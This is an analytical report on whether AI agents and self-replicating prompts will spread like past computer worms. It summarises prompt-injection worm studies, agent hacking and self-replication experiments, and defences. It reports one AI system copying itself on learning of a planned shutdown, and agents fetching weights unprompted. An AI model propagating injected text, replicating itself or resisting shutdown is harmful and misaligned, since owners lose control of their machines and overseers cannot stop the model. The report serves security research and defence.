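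| Mode | Chance of infecting a given vulnerable machine in ten minutes, if the worm used only this mode | Share of new infections |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.32 | 61% |
| Neighbourhood | 0.032 | 23% |
| Global | 0.000000077 | 16% |

84% of new infections occurred in or near subnets that already had an infected machine. This figure is approximate because an infected machine sent only about seven random probes a minute, and could easily have gone half an hour before one reached the telescope and revealed it. The researchers could therefore have mistaken the order in which machines caught the worm.

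Their model sorts machines into susceptible, infected and recovered. An infected machine used each mode for a fixed share of its probes and stayed infected for 156 minutes on average. Starting from the situation at 4 a.m., the model closely reproduced the rest of the outbreak. The researchers had estimated its parameters using data from the same day, which weakens this match as evidence for the model.

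The model's figures confirm that random probing alone could not have sustained Conficker, because each infected machine would have infected only about 0.5 others before it recovered. (This is the number of vulnerable machines times the global rate in the table, divided by the recovery rate of 0.064 per ten minutes.) Local probing was very effective but could not spread the worm beyond the infected machine's subnet.

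Neighbourhood probing, by contrast, caused a large but very slow outbreak on its own in the paper's simulation, which had 100,000 subnets with five vulnerable machines each. Neighbourhoods overlap, so the worm could spread from one block of addresses to the next and eventually reach most of them. By the paper's definition, then, random and local probing formed a critically hybrid pair, but the worm as a whole was not critically hybrid. The paper still concludes that with any single mode Conficker would have "vanished on the Internet without causing any significant impact", which holds only if an outbreak too slow to matter in practice doesn't count.

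Every pair of modes could also produce a large outbreak in the simulations, but this does not establish that closing one mode would have failed to contain Conficker, because the simulated worms devoted all their probes to the modes they had. An existing worm keeps sending probes through a blocked mode, so blocking it does not free up probes for the others. Conficker sent only 5.6% of its probes to neighbouring subnets. At that share, the paper's figures imply that each infected machine produced about 0.55 new victims through neighbourhood probing, about 0.46 through random probing and about 0.8 through local probing. On this rough count, closing any one mode would have left R between about 1.0 and 1.3, before allowing for victims that more than one mode would have reached. That is too close to 1 to say whether the worm would have died out.

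Conficker's modes were different ways of choosing which address to try, like the local and random probes of Code Red II, rather than separate channels like Nimda's. The researchers recognised Conficker's probes by a single network port, 445. The study therefore shows how different patterns of contact can reinforce each other, but it is poor evidence that a worm survives when a defender closes one of several channels.

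### Viruses that used two channels on phones

Early smartphone viruses spread through two separate channels. Some used Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, to reach phones within 10 to 30 metres. Others sent themselves to every number in the phone's address book in multimedia messages, which travelled instantly over any distance. CommWarrior, released in 2005, used both channels.

Wang, González and colleagues (2009) simulated mobile phone viruses in *Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses*, using a phone company's anonymised billing records, which listed each customer's calls and the nearest phone mast during each one. A virus could infect only phones with the operating system it was written for, so the outcome depended heavily on that system's share of all phones.

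A Bluetooth virus could eventually reach every susceptible phone, because people move around and pass others with infected phones. This took several months when the susceptible operating system ran on 1% of phones, but when it ran on 30%, the virus infected 85% of susceptible phones within hours.

A message virus took only hours to reach all the phones it could, but it might not reach many, because it could pass only between contacts whose phones ran the same operating system. When that system's share of phones was below about 9.5%, its users formed small, unconnected groups, and the virus could not leave the group where it started. At a share of 25%, the largest group held only 6% of the system's users, while at 75% it held 80%. In 2009 the most common smartphone operating system ran on about 3% of phones, which Wang and colleagues thought was the main reason no large outbreak had happened.

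A virus that used both channels and targeted a common system first spread quickly through the largest island by multimedia message, then crossed to the others by Bluetooth. A virus for a rare system relied on Bluetooth for nearly all its spread and was about as slow as one that used Bluetooth alone. Blocking multimedia messages would therefore have done little against a virus for a rare system, but it would have slowed an outbreak on a common system that otherwise took hours, giving antivirus companies time to respond. Blocking Bluetooth would have confined the virus to one island, which might be tiny or might contain most of the users.

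In this model an infected phone never recovers, as in Staniford's model of Code Red I. The model can show how fast and how far a virus might spread, but not whether ordinary clean-up would have kept the slower channel below an R of 1. Passing a threshold also doesn't guarantee an outbreak. *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) reported that no real outbreak of a mobile virus had yet been noticed, despite the large number of known viruses.

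### Slowing a spread without stopping it

Closing a channel can be worthwhile even when R stays above 1. In the email example with an R of 2.6, suppose that machines stay infected for a day on average and that owners patch them when they clean them. At first, the number infected doubles about every 10 hours, and the outbreak eventually reaches about 90% of machines. If the company closes email, R falls to 1.2, the initial doubling time rises to about three and a half days, and the outbreak eventually reaches about 31% of machines. If it closes the folders instead, R falls to 1.4, the initial doubling time rises to about 42 hours, and the outbreak eventually reaches about 51%.

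The extra days matter if the defender can use them. An antivirus company that needs six hours to analyse a worm gains a great deal when the doubling time goes from one hour to four. If nobody is working on a permanent fix, the delay helps less, because the worm still reaches many of the same machines later. The worm can also reinfect machines that owners clean but don't patch, and it may then circulate indefinitely at a lower level.

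Shortening the time machines stay infected can also slow a spread, but a modest reduction may do little. In the Conficker model, cutting the average infection time from 156 minutes to 120 did not significantly change the size of the outbreak. The researchers thought cooperation among machines in the same part of the network was more promising, because so much of the infection happened there.

An outbreak can continue for some time after R falls below 1. If 10,000 machines are already infected when a defender reduces R to 0.7, they can lead to about 23,000 more infections before the worm dies out. At an R of 0.8, the figure is about 40,000. If the defender takes the same measure when only 100 machines are infected, these figures are a hundred times smaller.

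In some models the delay matters even more. Van den Driessche describes diseases, including some with imperfect vaccines, that die out when few people are infected but persist once many are, even with R somewhat below 1. A measure that would have prevented such an outbreak may be too weak to end it, so health authorities have to lower R further.

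## The case that agents will spread as multi-channel worms did

Agents read text written by strangers, act on some of it, and write text that other agents read. People who expect agents to spread as Nimda did argue that this is all a worm needs. If text gets agents to follow it and pass it on, its R depends on how many agents it reaches and how many of them comply. Each new channel lets the text reach more agents, so a defender who closes one removes only that channel's share of the spread. According to Cross, OpenAI also likened the self-replicating prompts that GPT-Red found to a computer worm.

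Supporters add that agents are harder to fix than the servers of 2001, because Microsoft could patch the flaw that both Code Red worms used. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading systems built from language models, points out that no patch can remove the weakness an agent worm exploits, because that weakness is the instruction following that makes agents useful. Such a worm would also have many paths to spread through text, since agents with different roles pass free text to one another in 10 of the 15 trading systems the study examined.

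### How Nimda's routes match agents' channels

Most of Nimda's five routes have a counterpart among the channels that a self-replicating prompt can use, but some of the matches are loose.

| Nimda's route | Nearest channel for a self-replicating prompt | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Email and chat messages between agents | Close. An infected host writes to contacts it already has. |
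| Open network shares | Shared documents and code | Close. One host writes a file and another opens it. |
| Infected web pages | Web pages that agents fetch | Partial. Nimda infected the web server as well as the visitor. |
| Web server flaw | None | A prompt cannot scan for machines to attack. |
| Back doors left by earlier worms | Text left in an agent's memory or settings | Partial. Both can restart an infection after the owner has closed the original route. |

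Agents also have a channel that Nimda lacked. Many can install add-ons, often called skills, from public marketplaces, and a skill can contain instructions.

Researchers have demonstrated spread through several of these channels. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of prompt-injection attacks, describes AgentHopper, a demonstration attack on AI coding assistants, which used code repositories both to persist and to spread. The survey breaks attacks into stages, such as gaining privileges, persisting and moving to other systems. AI worms completed more stages than any other category of attack, and two of the three worms in the survey completed five.

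However, a count of channels can overstate how many work in parallel. If an agent has to receive a message, store it and later recall it before passing it on, messages and memory are serial channels. Two early demonstrations, Morris II and Prompt Infection, depended on a sequence like this.

### Morris II

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrated a self-replicating prompt, named Morris II after the Morris worm of 1988, that could spread among AI email assistants. Before drafting an email, the assistant software retrieved the most relevant of the user's old messages and gave them to the model. The prompt could spread only if an assistant stored the infected email, retrieved it for a later task and copied the prompt into a new message.

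The researchers built their own assistant and tested it on real emails from Enron, an American energy company whose archive became public after its collapse. For each of 20 employees, they built a mailbox of 100 emails and added the infected one. They ran the test 3,000 times with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1,000 times for each of three tasks: writing a new email from a subject line, expanding a user's draft, and replying to a message. The attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the infected email, copied its text exactly and added private information from the mailbox.

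When the assistant retrieved 20 emails at a time to write a reply or expand a draft, about 20% of attempts succeeded. The rate was lower for new emails, because a subject line alone seldom led the assistant to retrieve the infected message. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the worm would reach a new assistant about once in every five emails. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because they counted any altered copy as a failure even if it might still have worked.

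They also tested whether the text would survive repeated copying, using 50 chains that each passed through all 20 employees. Success stayed above 90% up to the eleventh hop, then fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth, depending on how many emails the model saw at once. These rates apply only once the assistant has retrieved the infected email, which appears to have been the main obstacle in the first test, so they don't show that a chain of 20 infections was likely. Success also depended on the model, and at the twentieth hop it was still about 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had dropped to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

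*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a later version of the work, renamed the worm RAGworm and reported that each infected client compromised 20 new ones within one to three days. If one email in five still succeeded, that would take about 100 emails, each to a different person with a similar assistant that was not yet infected. Few offices in 2025 would have met that condition. Users also had to send what their assistants drafted, with the copied text visible in the draft.

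Cohen and colleagues proposed a detector called the Virtual Donkey. It compares each email the model writes with the emails the model was given, and warns the user if too much of the text is the same. In their main test, it caught every infected email and raised a false alarm on about one in 66 harmless ones. It did less well on Hillary Clinton's emails from her time as Secretary of State. The researchers had not tested it against prompts designed to evade it, and described it as a way to make attacks harder rather than a complete defence.

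They also considered letting assistants store emails only from known senders. This could block a stranger's first email, but every later copy would come from an infected colleague, who would probably be a known sender. Nimda entered companies in much the same way, through email that their firewalls allowed.

### Prompt Infection

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied agents that send messages directly to one another. In their first experiment, one agent read an email, PDF or web page and passed its work down a chain of other agents that planned, summarised, edited and wrote. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the researchers tested 360 combinations of user request and attack.

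In one arrangement, every agent saw the whole conversation, and in the other, each saw only part of what earlier agents had written. Success was about 20% lower in the second, because a single agent's failure to copy the text ended the chain. In the first, later agents could still read the text after an earlier one had failed to pass it on. The shared history therefore worked as a parallel channel. This comparison is the closest that Morris II, Prompt Infection or AgentWorm comes to directly testing whether adding a channel increases spread.

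The comparison of models gives some support to the view that agents will spread infections readily. When an attack on GPT-3.5 failed, the model had often tried to comply but made a mistake. GPT-4o more often ignored the attack, but once infected it made fewer copying errors. A more capable model may therefore be harder to infect but better at passing the infection on.

In a second experiment, Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. They infected one agent themselves, and the text spread to all 10 agents in the smallest town by turn 4.7 on average and to all 50 in the largest by about turn 11. The infection followed the same logistic curve that Staniford fitted to Code Red I.

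But this happened only when the agents' memory system favoured the infected text. Each agent recalled just three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important the model had rated them. When the text received an ordinary rating, the agents recalled other memories instead, and the infection died out after three turns. The change in memory alone ended the outbreak, even though the agents could still talk as freely as before, so the channels in this town were serial, as they were in Morris II.

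Lee and Tiwari also tested a defence that labels each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. Alone, the label reduced the attacks' success rate by only 5%. Adding an instruction never to change the user's request cut the rate to 3%, and pairing the label instead with a symbol that set agents' text apart from users' stopped every attack they tried. They had written those attacks by hand and warned that computer-generated ones might get through.

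### AgentWorm

AgentWorm is a more realistic test, because Zhang and colleagues ran it on unmodified copies of OpenClaw, a platform that people use. They kept the agents on an isolated network and tried to infect them in three ways, through a web page, a skill from a marketplace, and a direct message. A trial succeeded only if the agent stored the worm's text in its settings, carried out a test action after restarting, and passed the text on.

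In the latest version of the paper, 63% of 2,250 trials on five models succeeded. An earlier version, titled ClawWorm, reported 85% success in 180 trials on one model, MiniMax M2.5. Most of the drop probably comes from the added models, since results varied widely between models. The skill route succeeded most often, at 82% across all five models.

| Route | Success rate on the four models used to test defences |
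|---|---|
| Web page | 54% |
| Skill from a marketplace | 81% |
| Direct message | 59% |

Infections could also pass through several agents in a row. In the earlier version, the researchers started five chains of direct messages and followed each for up to five hops. Three chains reached the fifth hop, and 20 of the 22 attempted hops succeeded. All ten attempts at the first two hops worked, but only 10 of the 12 later attempts did, as the models' paraphrasing made the text vaguer.

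The web and skill routes did not have this problem, because each new agent read the same page or skill. But removing that page or skill would stop it from infecting more agents, as with the one-to-many distribution that Weaver and colleagues describe.

Earlier demonstrations were also limited to one platform each, as *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* notes. This would matter for agents as it did for phone viruses, which could not spread far when few phones ran the right operating system. Zhang and colleagues therefore adapted their attack to Hermes Agent, a platform with separate code and additional safeguards. There, 67% of trials reached the test action and 78% passed the text on. An attack would still have to suit each platform, but switching platforms does not appear to make agents safe.

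### AgentWorm's reproduction number

Zhang and colleagues estimate R, the average number of agents that one infected agent infects, by multiplying the number of agents it contacts by the success rate. At a success rate of 63%, R is 1.26 if each infected agent contacts two others, so the infection spreads. If each contacts only one, R is 0.63 and the infection dies out. They took the success rate from the experiment but assumed the number of contacts.

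The calculation assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts. In practice, some agents post to large groups while others talk only to their owners. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated assistants whose users exchange files and found that a few infected agents caused most of the new infections. Epidemiologists call this superspreading and describe it with a number, k, which is smaller when transmission is more uneven. Estimates of k for COVID-19 range from roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

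Uneven transmission makes an outbreak less predictable. Suppose R is 2 and one agent is infected. If every infected agent is equally likely to infect others, the infection dies out by chance about 20% of the time. If k is 0.5, it dies out about 64% of the time, because the first agent probably infects few others or none. Outbreaks that survive tend to start with a large burst of infections. Networks with a few extremely well-connected hosts are also easier to infect. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites work showing that the threshold for a lasting infection can fall toward zero on such networks. AgentWorm's average could therefore overstate the chance of an outbreak when the first infected agent is an ordinary one, and understate it when that agent is a busy one.

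Zhang and colleagues reset every agent before each trial, so no trial could affect the next. Outside a laboratory, an agent that has refused a request once may refuse it every time, and two agents with the same model and settings may well respond alike. A success rate of 63% could mean that each agent has a 63% chance of infection at every contact, or that 63% of agents always comply and the rest never do. In the second case, further attempts through other channels would infect no more agents.

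Each trial also involved more than one message. In the earlier version, the infected agent could make three attempts, each with up to four turns of conversation, so a "contact" in the formula should mean an exchange of about that length. An agent that posts once in a busy group would probably infect fewer than 63% of the members.

R also depends on how long an infection lasts. In the earlier version, Zhang and colleagues restarted three infected agents five times each. The infecting text survived all 15 restarts, and the agents acted on it after 12 of them. None of the agents removed the text, so an owner or outside software would have to do so. The latest version includes recovery in its estimate of R, but the tests did not measure how quickly real owners would notice an infection.

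A single success rate for the whole population hides differences between models. Two offices might use different models, one that becomes infected in 90% of contacts and one that becomes infected in 10%. If each infected agent makes 1.5 contacts and everyone mixes freely, R is 0.75 and the infection dies out. If agents contact only colleagues in their own office, R is 1.35 in the first office and 0.15 in the second. The infection can then spread through the first office even though the average R is below 1.

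### What happened when defenders blocked part of AgentWorm

OpenClaw has optional controls that restrict which commands an agent can run on its computer. Zhang and colleagues tested both these command filters and a sandbox on all three routes. A sandbox is a sealed environment that, when the session ends, discards any changes the agent made.

| Stage | No added control | Command filter | Sandbox |
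|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stored the text | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent carried out the test action | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent passed the text on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

The command filter stopped the test action completely, but most agents still stored the text and passed it on. The researchers compare these agents to people who carry a disease without symptoms. An operator who looked only for harmful commands would think the infection was gone.

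The command filter prevented the damage but closed none of AgentWorm's routes, and it reduced the share of agents that passed the text on by only about 8%. It differs from the server patch that failed to contain Nimda, because the patch did close one of that worm's routes. A closer comparison from 2001 would be a tool that stopped Nimda from giving guest accounts administrator privileges but let it keep emailing itself. The experiment shows that blocking a worm's harmful action may not stop it from spreading, but it doesn't test whether closing one channel would.

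Written warnings in the agents' settings show more clearly how one defence affects different routes. The strictest warnings told agents not to follow instructions in a message, web page or skill to change their own settings. Success fell from 54% to 25% on the web route, from 59% to 35% by direct message, and from 81% to 50% through skills, which remained the most successful of the three routes.

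Several defences together can do better. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 ways of attacking a system of six agents, and four changes to the system's design reduced the attacks' overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The study measured whether injected instructions worked, but not whether agents passed them on to other agents.

The sandbox stopped AgentWorm on every route, but hardly anyone seems to use it. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw settings files on GitHub in April 2026. None turned on the sandbox, and only three restricted commands. Fifty-one required a login to reach the agent, but a login doesn't stop infected text that arrives in a conversation the agent is already allowed to join. One user had complained that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day. Published files may not represent all OpenClaw users, but the pattern resembles 2001, when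 Nimda spread through weaknesses for which fixes had been available for months.

### From success rates to an epidemic

The main weakness of this view is that nobody has measured how a multi-channel infection spreads among agents in ordinary use. AgentWorm had three routes, but each trial tested only one, and an infected agent passed the text on by the same route it had arrived by. The results show that each route can work, but not how much a second route would add to the first.

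Whether closing one route would contain an infection depends on how many new agents an infected one would reach by each route. Suppose a worm could use all three routes, each route reached different agents, and the success rates in the table of routes held. With an average of half a contact per route, R would be 0.97 and the infection would die out with every route open. With 0.8 contacts per route, R would be 1.55. Closing the skill route would lower it to 0.90, but closing either of the others would leave it above 1. With one contact per route, R would be 1.94 and would stay above 1 whichever single route was closed. The three studies provide no measurements of contacts in real use that would show which case is closest to the truth.

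Zhang and colleagues expect a real infection to spread more slowly than theirs did. In ordinary channels, many other messages compete for an agent's attention, and people reading along might notice a strange request and step in. Some owners also change the default settings, and some platforms shorten or filter messages. The researchers argue that the underlying weaknesses would remain, and that agents will become more exposed as they gain autonomy and connections.

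Prompt Infection was the only one of the three demonstrations to follow an outbreak through a whole population. Its largest town had 50 agents, all running GPT-4o, and they could infect one another only by conversation.

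## The case that agents will be harder to contain than worms

Nimda could spread only by the five routes its author gave it, so once analysts had read its code, which took only a few hours, defenders knew every way it could reach a new machine. Some researchers expect defenders to lose this advantage with agents, because an agent that copies itself to other machines can examine each one and decide how to get in. Nobody can list its routes in advance, even with a captured copy to study. David Lie, a computer security professor at the University of Toronto, said in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (2026) that earlier worms could only follow their designer's instructions, but one that runs on AI "can learn".

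The argument applies mainly to self-replicating agents, because the text of a self-replicating prompt is fixed. However, an agent that reads such a prompt may find its own way to carry it out, and OpenAI's agents have already used a channel that nobody set up for them.

### How a choice of routes changes R

Suppose a worm makes ten attempts to infect other machines before someone removes it. Five go by email and succeed 20% of the time, and five go through shared folders and succeed 14% of the time, so R is 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7. If the company closes email, an ordinary worm keeps sending useless messages, R falls to 0.7 and the outbreak ends. An agent that started with the same split could detect that its emails were failing and make all ten attempts through shared folders. R would then be 1.4, enough for the infection to keep spreading with a method the agent already had.

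If the company closes both channels, the ordinary worm's R falls to zero. But if the agent finds a third way in that works 12% of the time, its R is 1.2. The company could not have learned of this route by watching the outbreak, because the agent did not need it while easier routes were open.

R after a closure is therefore the R observed before it, minus the closed channel's contribution, plus the contributions of redirected attempts and any new routes. A defender can estimate the first two quantities from an outbreak in progress, but the last two depend on what the agent does after the closure. The target reproduction number also leaves out unknown routes, because the next-generation matrix used to calculate it has no entries for them. A result below 1 then shows only that the known routes would not sustain the infection.

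A defender can still limit R by studying the network instead of the worm. If no remaining way into any machine works more than 8% of the time, ten attempts cannot produce an R above 0.8, whichever routes the agent picks. Removing infections sooner also helps against routes nobody has listed, because if the agent has time for only five attempts instead of ten, its R halves on every route.

### The Toronto worm

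The most direct evidence that an agent can choose its routes comes from a worm that Guan and colleagues built at the University of Toronto. They released it into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company network, with Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices. The worm ran on a freely available model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor. It started on one machine, with no information about the others and no human help. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each.

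On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Copies made further copies for five generations on average and seven at most. The worm took about five days to reach half the network.

At first, the number of infected machines rose by a roughly constant amount each day, whereas the number infected by Code Red I initially doubled every 23 minutes. A network of 33 machines is too small to show whether growth would become exponential in a larger one, so these runs don't provide a value of R that can be applied to other networks.

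Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. Most of the failures came from mistakes in the code the model wrote. When one copy failed, others tried the same machine with a new plan, and often one got in. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that people may have to release agents of their own to hunt such worms.

However, after a week of repeated attempts, the worm still did not control around ten of the 33 machines on average. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, four attempts would capture about 90% of machines, so some machines must have been much harder for this model than others.

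Guan and colleagues claim that patching one flaw would not stop such a worm. Their network supports this because its machines had many different weaknesses, so a patch for one flaw would have protected only the machines that had no other exploitable flaw. A conventional worm with a long enough list of attacks could also have survived one patch, but someone would have had to write that list in advance, and defenders who captured the worm could have read it.

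The test of new flaws is stronger evidence. The researchers included three machines with flaws published in 2026, after the model's training had ended, and let the worm consult public information about those flaws. It took full control of the machine in 41 of 67 attempts. Guan and colleagues think a worm like theirs could start using a new flaw within hours of publication, before most owners could patch it. By comparison, Code Red I appeared more than three weeks after the flaw it exploited became public.

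The researchers also claim that AI companies could not stop the worm by having their models refuse to help, because it used no company's service. It was designed to run its own model on the machines it captured. In the main experiment, though, the researchers supplied the computing power from a shared pool because they had too few graphics processors to equip every network. They acknowledge that this may have made the worm spread faster. In a separate test, the worm got its model running on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

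Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a graphics processor. Copies on the other 28 had to send their requests to a machine that could run the model. The researchers write that removing any single machine would not halt the worm, which is true as long as the surviving copies can still reach a machine that can run the model.

The network was also easy to attack. Every machine had at least one exploitable weakness, none had antivirus software, and nobody was defending them. Every machine could connect to every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. They expect even basic segmentation, which divides a network into parts that cannot freely connect, to substantially limit the worm's reach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that defenders could still break the worm's paths by cancelling stolen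 passwords, isolating machines and patching. Segmentation helps against an agent that picks its own routes because it blocks many routes at once, including some the defender may not know about.

In a few cases, the worm rewrote parts of its own code after a failed attempt, sometimes to get around a security control on the machine. This is the closest the experiment came to showing how an agent responds to an obstacle. The worm did not get past the outer barriers, which the researchers had placed beyond the reach of anything running on the virtual machines.

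### Palisade's and Fudan's replication tests

Models have become much better at copying AI systems to other machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this ability at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. The researchers told each model to break into a server and install a language model there, along with the software the installed model needed to act as an agent. A run succeeded if the installed model answered requests.

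| Model | Released | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

The rise from 6% to 81% took three releases and nine months. However, the 81% rate applies only to the first hop. Claude could not copy itself because Anthropic keeps its weights private, so it installed Qwen3.5-122B, a model that anyone can download. Qwen would have had to carry out the later hops, and it succeeded in only 19% of its own runs against the same server. The best result for a model copying its own weights was 33%, from the smaller Qwen3.6-27B.

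Refusals lowered these rates. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. A company can keep its own model's refusals in place, but Guan and colleagues point out that people who run a downloaded model can get around its refusals.

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make another copy. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second server and 6% against a third. Each server had a different weakness, so the lower rates may reflect harder targets rather than worse copies. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. After one instruction at the start, the agent decided how to break into each machine and used a different weakness at each hop, but the researchers had chosen the order of the machines in advance.

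In most successful runs, the agent copied the model's weights from the machine it was already on, but in a few it downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, without anyone having suggested it. Downloading the weights could weaken a defence based on monitoring for very large files moving between a company's machines. Critics in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* consider that defence a serious obstacle to such agents.

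Each of Palisade's servers had a single, easily exploited weakness and no additional protection. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test systems to "soft jelly". He saw value in the research but thought the results might look far less alarming in a real company with even moderate monitoring.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai told 32 AI systems to copy themselves onto another device. The systems were given access to the device, so they didn't have to break in. Eleven of them succeeded at least once in ten trials. Larger models generally did better, with success rising from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

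These results show that some systems could set themselves up on an unfamiliar machine, but not whether any could get past a defence. A few set themselves up even when the researchers restricted the network or left the device short of software and disk space, whereas a worm of 2001 would have failed on a machine that lacked something it needed. In another scenario, a system working on an unrelated task learned that people planned to shut it down and copied itself without being told to.

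*RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues, tested five leading models on separate parts of replication, including obtaining computing power and staying on a machine for a long time. It found that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, though the models completed many of the parts and were improving quickly. This is compatible with the Fudan finding, because Fudan's systems already had a device to copy themselves to.

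### Anthropic's forecast for small models

The Toronto worm needed a type of graphics processor found mostly in data centres and research laboratories. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported on whether cheaper devices would be enough, and CBS News covered their work on 13 October in *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. They tried small models on different hardware, and tested whether cheap devices could run a larger model together and whether an agent could spread through a whole network of them.

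Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes the first of these tests. The researchers divided a model with 26 billion parameters among 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each and none of which could have held it alone. The model ran, but it produced only 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). The Toronto worm needed hundreds of responses from its model for every target. If a worm on these boxes needed 300 responses of 200 tokens each, it would spend nearly two days on one target. That roughly matches Zhou and Freeman's estimate that the number of copies would double over days.

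The second test used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, with a worm on one of them. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got a working model onto all eight in four of five trials. It reached seven in the other trial, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

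The forecast that small models may be "months away" from replicating is an extrapolation from their past improvement. Zhou and Freeman measured how quickly small models had improved and calculated that, at the same rate, these models would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026. They wrote that small self-replicating agents "may be possible soon after". Even if small models keep improving at that rate, the forecast covers only success in the simplified test, and replicating across a real network could be considerably harder.

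They also found that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Nimda's copies did not get better at spreading. If an agent's copies do, an R measured early in an outbreak will be too low for later generations, even if no channel opens or closes.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, said on X that Anthropic had "engineered" the experiment to succeed. Nolan reports his objections that Anthropic's own software launched the agents, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds the objection that GLM-5.2, the model directing the spread, ran somewhere else, while the model it installed on the devices had only 8 billion parameters.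 Small models could not yet complete the whole process, so the installed model probably could not have continued without GLM-5.2. Claude's success in Palisade's test has the same limitation.

Zhou and Freeman acknowledged much of this. Saxton notes that they called the results an upper bound because the devices required no login, and that they wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

They were also concerned that nobody could switch such an agent off from one place. A company can shut down a model it runs in its own data centres, but no company controls a model running on television boxes in people's homes. 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' calculation that Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, could have run about 133,000 copies, with each copy using 15 devices.

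Like Code Red and Nimda, a self-replicating agent would have no central off switch, so in this respect it would be harder to stop than a chatbot but no harder than a worm. It might be easier to stop than a worm if its copies had to download their weights from a public site, because the site could remove the model. Zhou and Freeman's other point is that an agent could work out how to use unfamiliar devices by itself, which would make it harder to contain than a worm. Owners would have to clean or protect millions of machines separately, without knowing everything they had to protect them against.

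### Choosing known routes and inventing new ones

The Toronto and Palisade experiments show that agents can choose among known kinds of weakness when nobody is trying to stop them. The Toronto worm used published flaws, badly chosen settings and reused passwords, but no previously unknown flaws. Guan and colleagues reply that most real attacks rely on the same kinds of weakness. A defender could in principle find and fix all these weaknesses, but because the agent can choose among them, that is a much larger job than patching the single flaw Code Red used, which many owners were slow to do.

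None of these experiments shows an agent inventing a new route while a defender closes the old ones. Guan and colleagues did not patch a flaw partway through a run to see whether the worm would find another way into the same machine. They note that the largest models can discover previously unknown flaws, but those models need far more computing power than the worm would be likely to capture. The small model that could run on a captured machine relied on weaknesses that people had already described. An agent that could run on a captured machine and also discover new flaws would support the argument much better, and the rapid improvement of small models is the main reason to expect one.

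Defenders can use the same models, however. Lie told Scientific American that AI can repair hidden weaknesses as well as find them, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch weak machines before an attacker reaches them. Whether this helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on how quickly owners apply the repairs, and in 2001 they were slow to do so.

An agent also needs time to work out a new route. Code Red I spread across the Internet in less than a day, while the Toronto worm took five days to reach about 17 machines. If an agent needs two days to find a new way in and the machine's owner removes it after one, a choice of routes doesn't help it. Guan and colleagues expect this delay to shrink as models become more efficient and hardware gets faster.

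## The case that agents will spread less readily than worms

Nimda was a file of about 57 kilobytes that ran on most Windows machines, and each copy worked as well as the last. Nothing that spreads among AI agents has all these advantages. A capable model is too large to move unnoticed, and models often garble or refuse the text they would have to pass on. Some security specialists and AI researchers therefore expect agents to have a lower R than the worms of 2001, perhaps low enough that closing one channel would end an outbreak. They also point out that the flaws behind the biggest worms are rare, and that nobody has yet reported an outbreak among agents outside a laboratory.

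### Size, hardware and traffic

A self-replicating agent has to bring its model along or download it. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, told Live Science that the agent in Palisade's tests copied a weight file of about 119 gigabytes. The file is roughly two million times the size of Nimda.

The table shows how long one copy would take to transfer if nothing else used the connection. It assumes a 1-gigabit-per-second office network and a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second.

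| What moves | Size | Office network | Home upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimda | 57 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | About 0.02 seconds |
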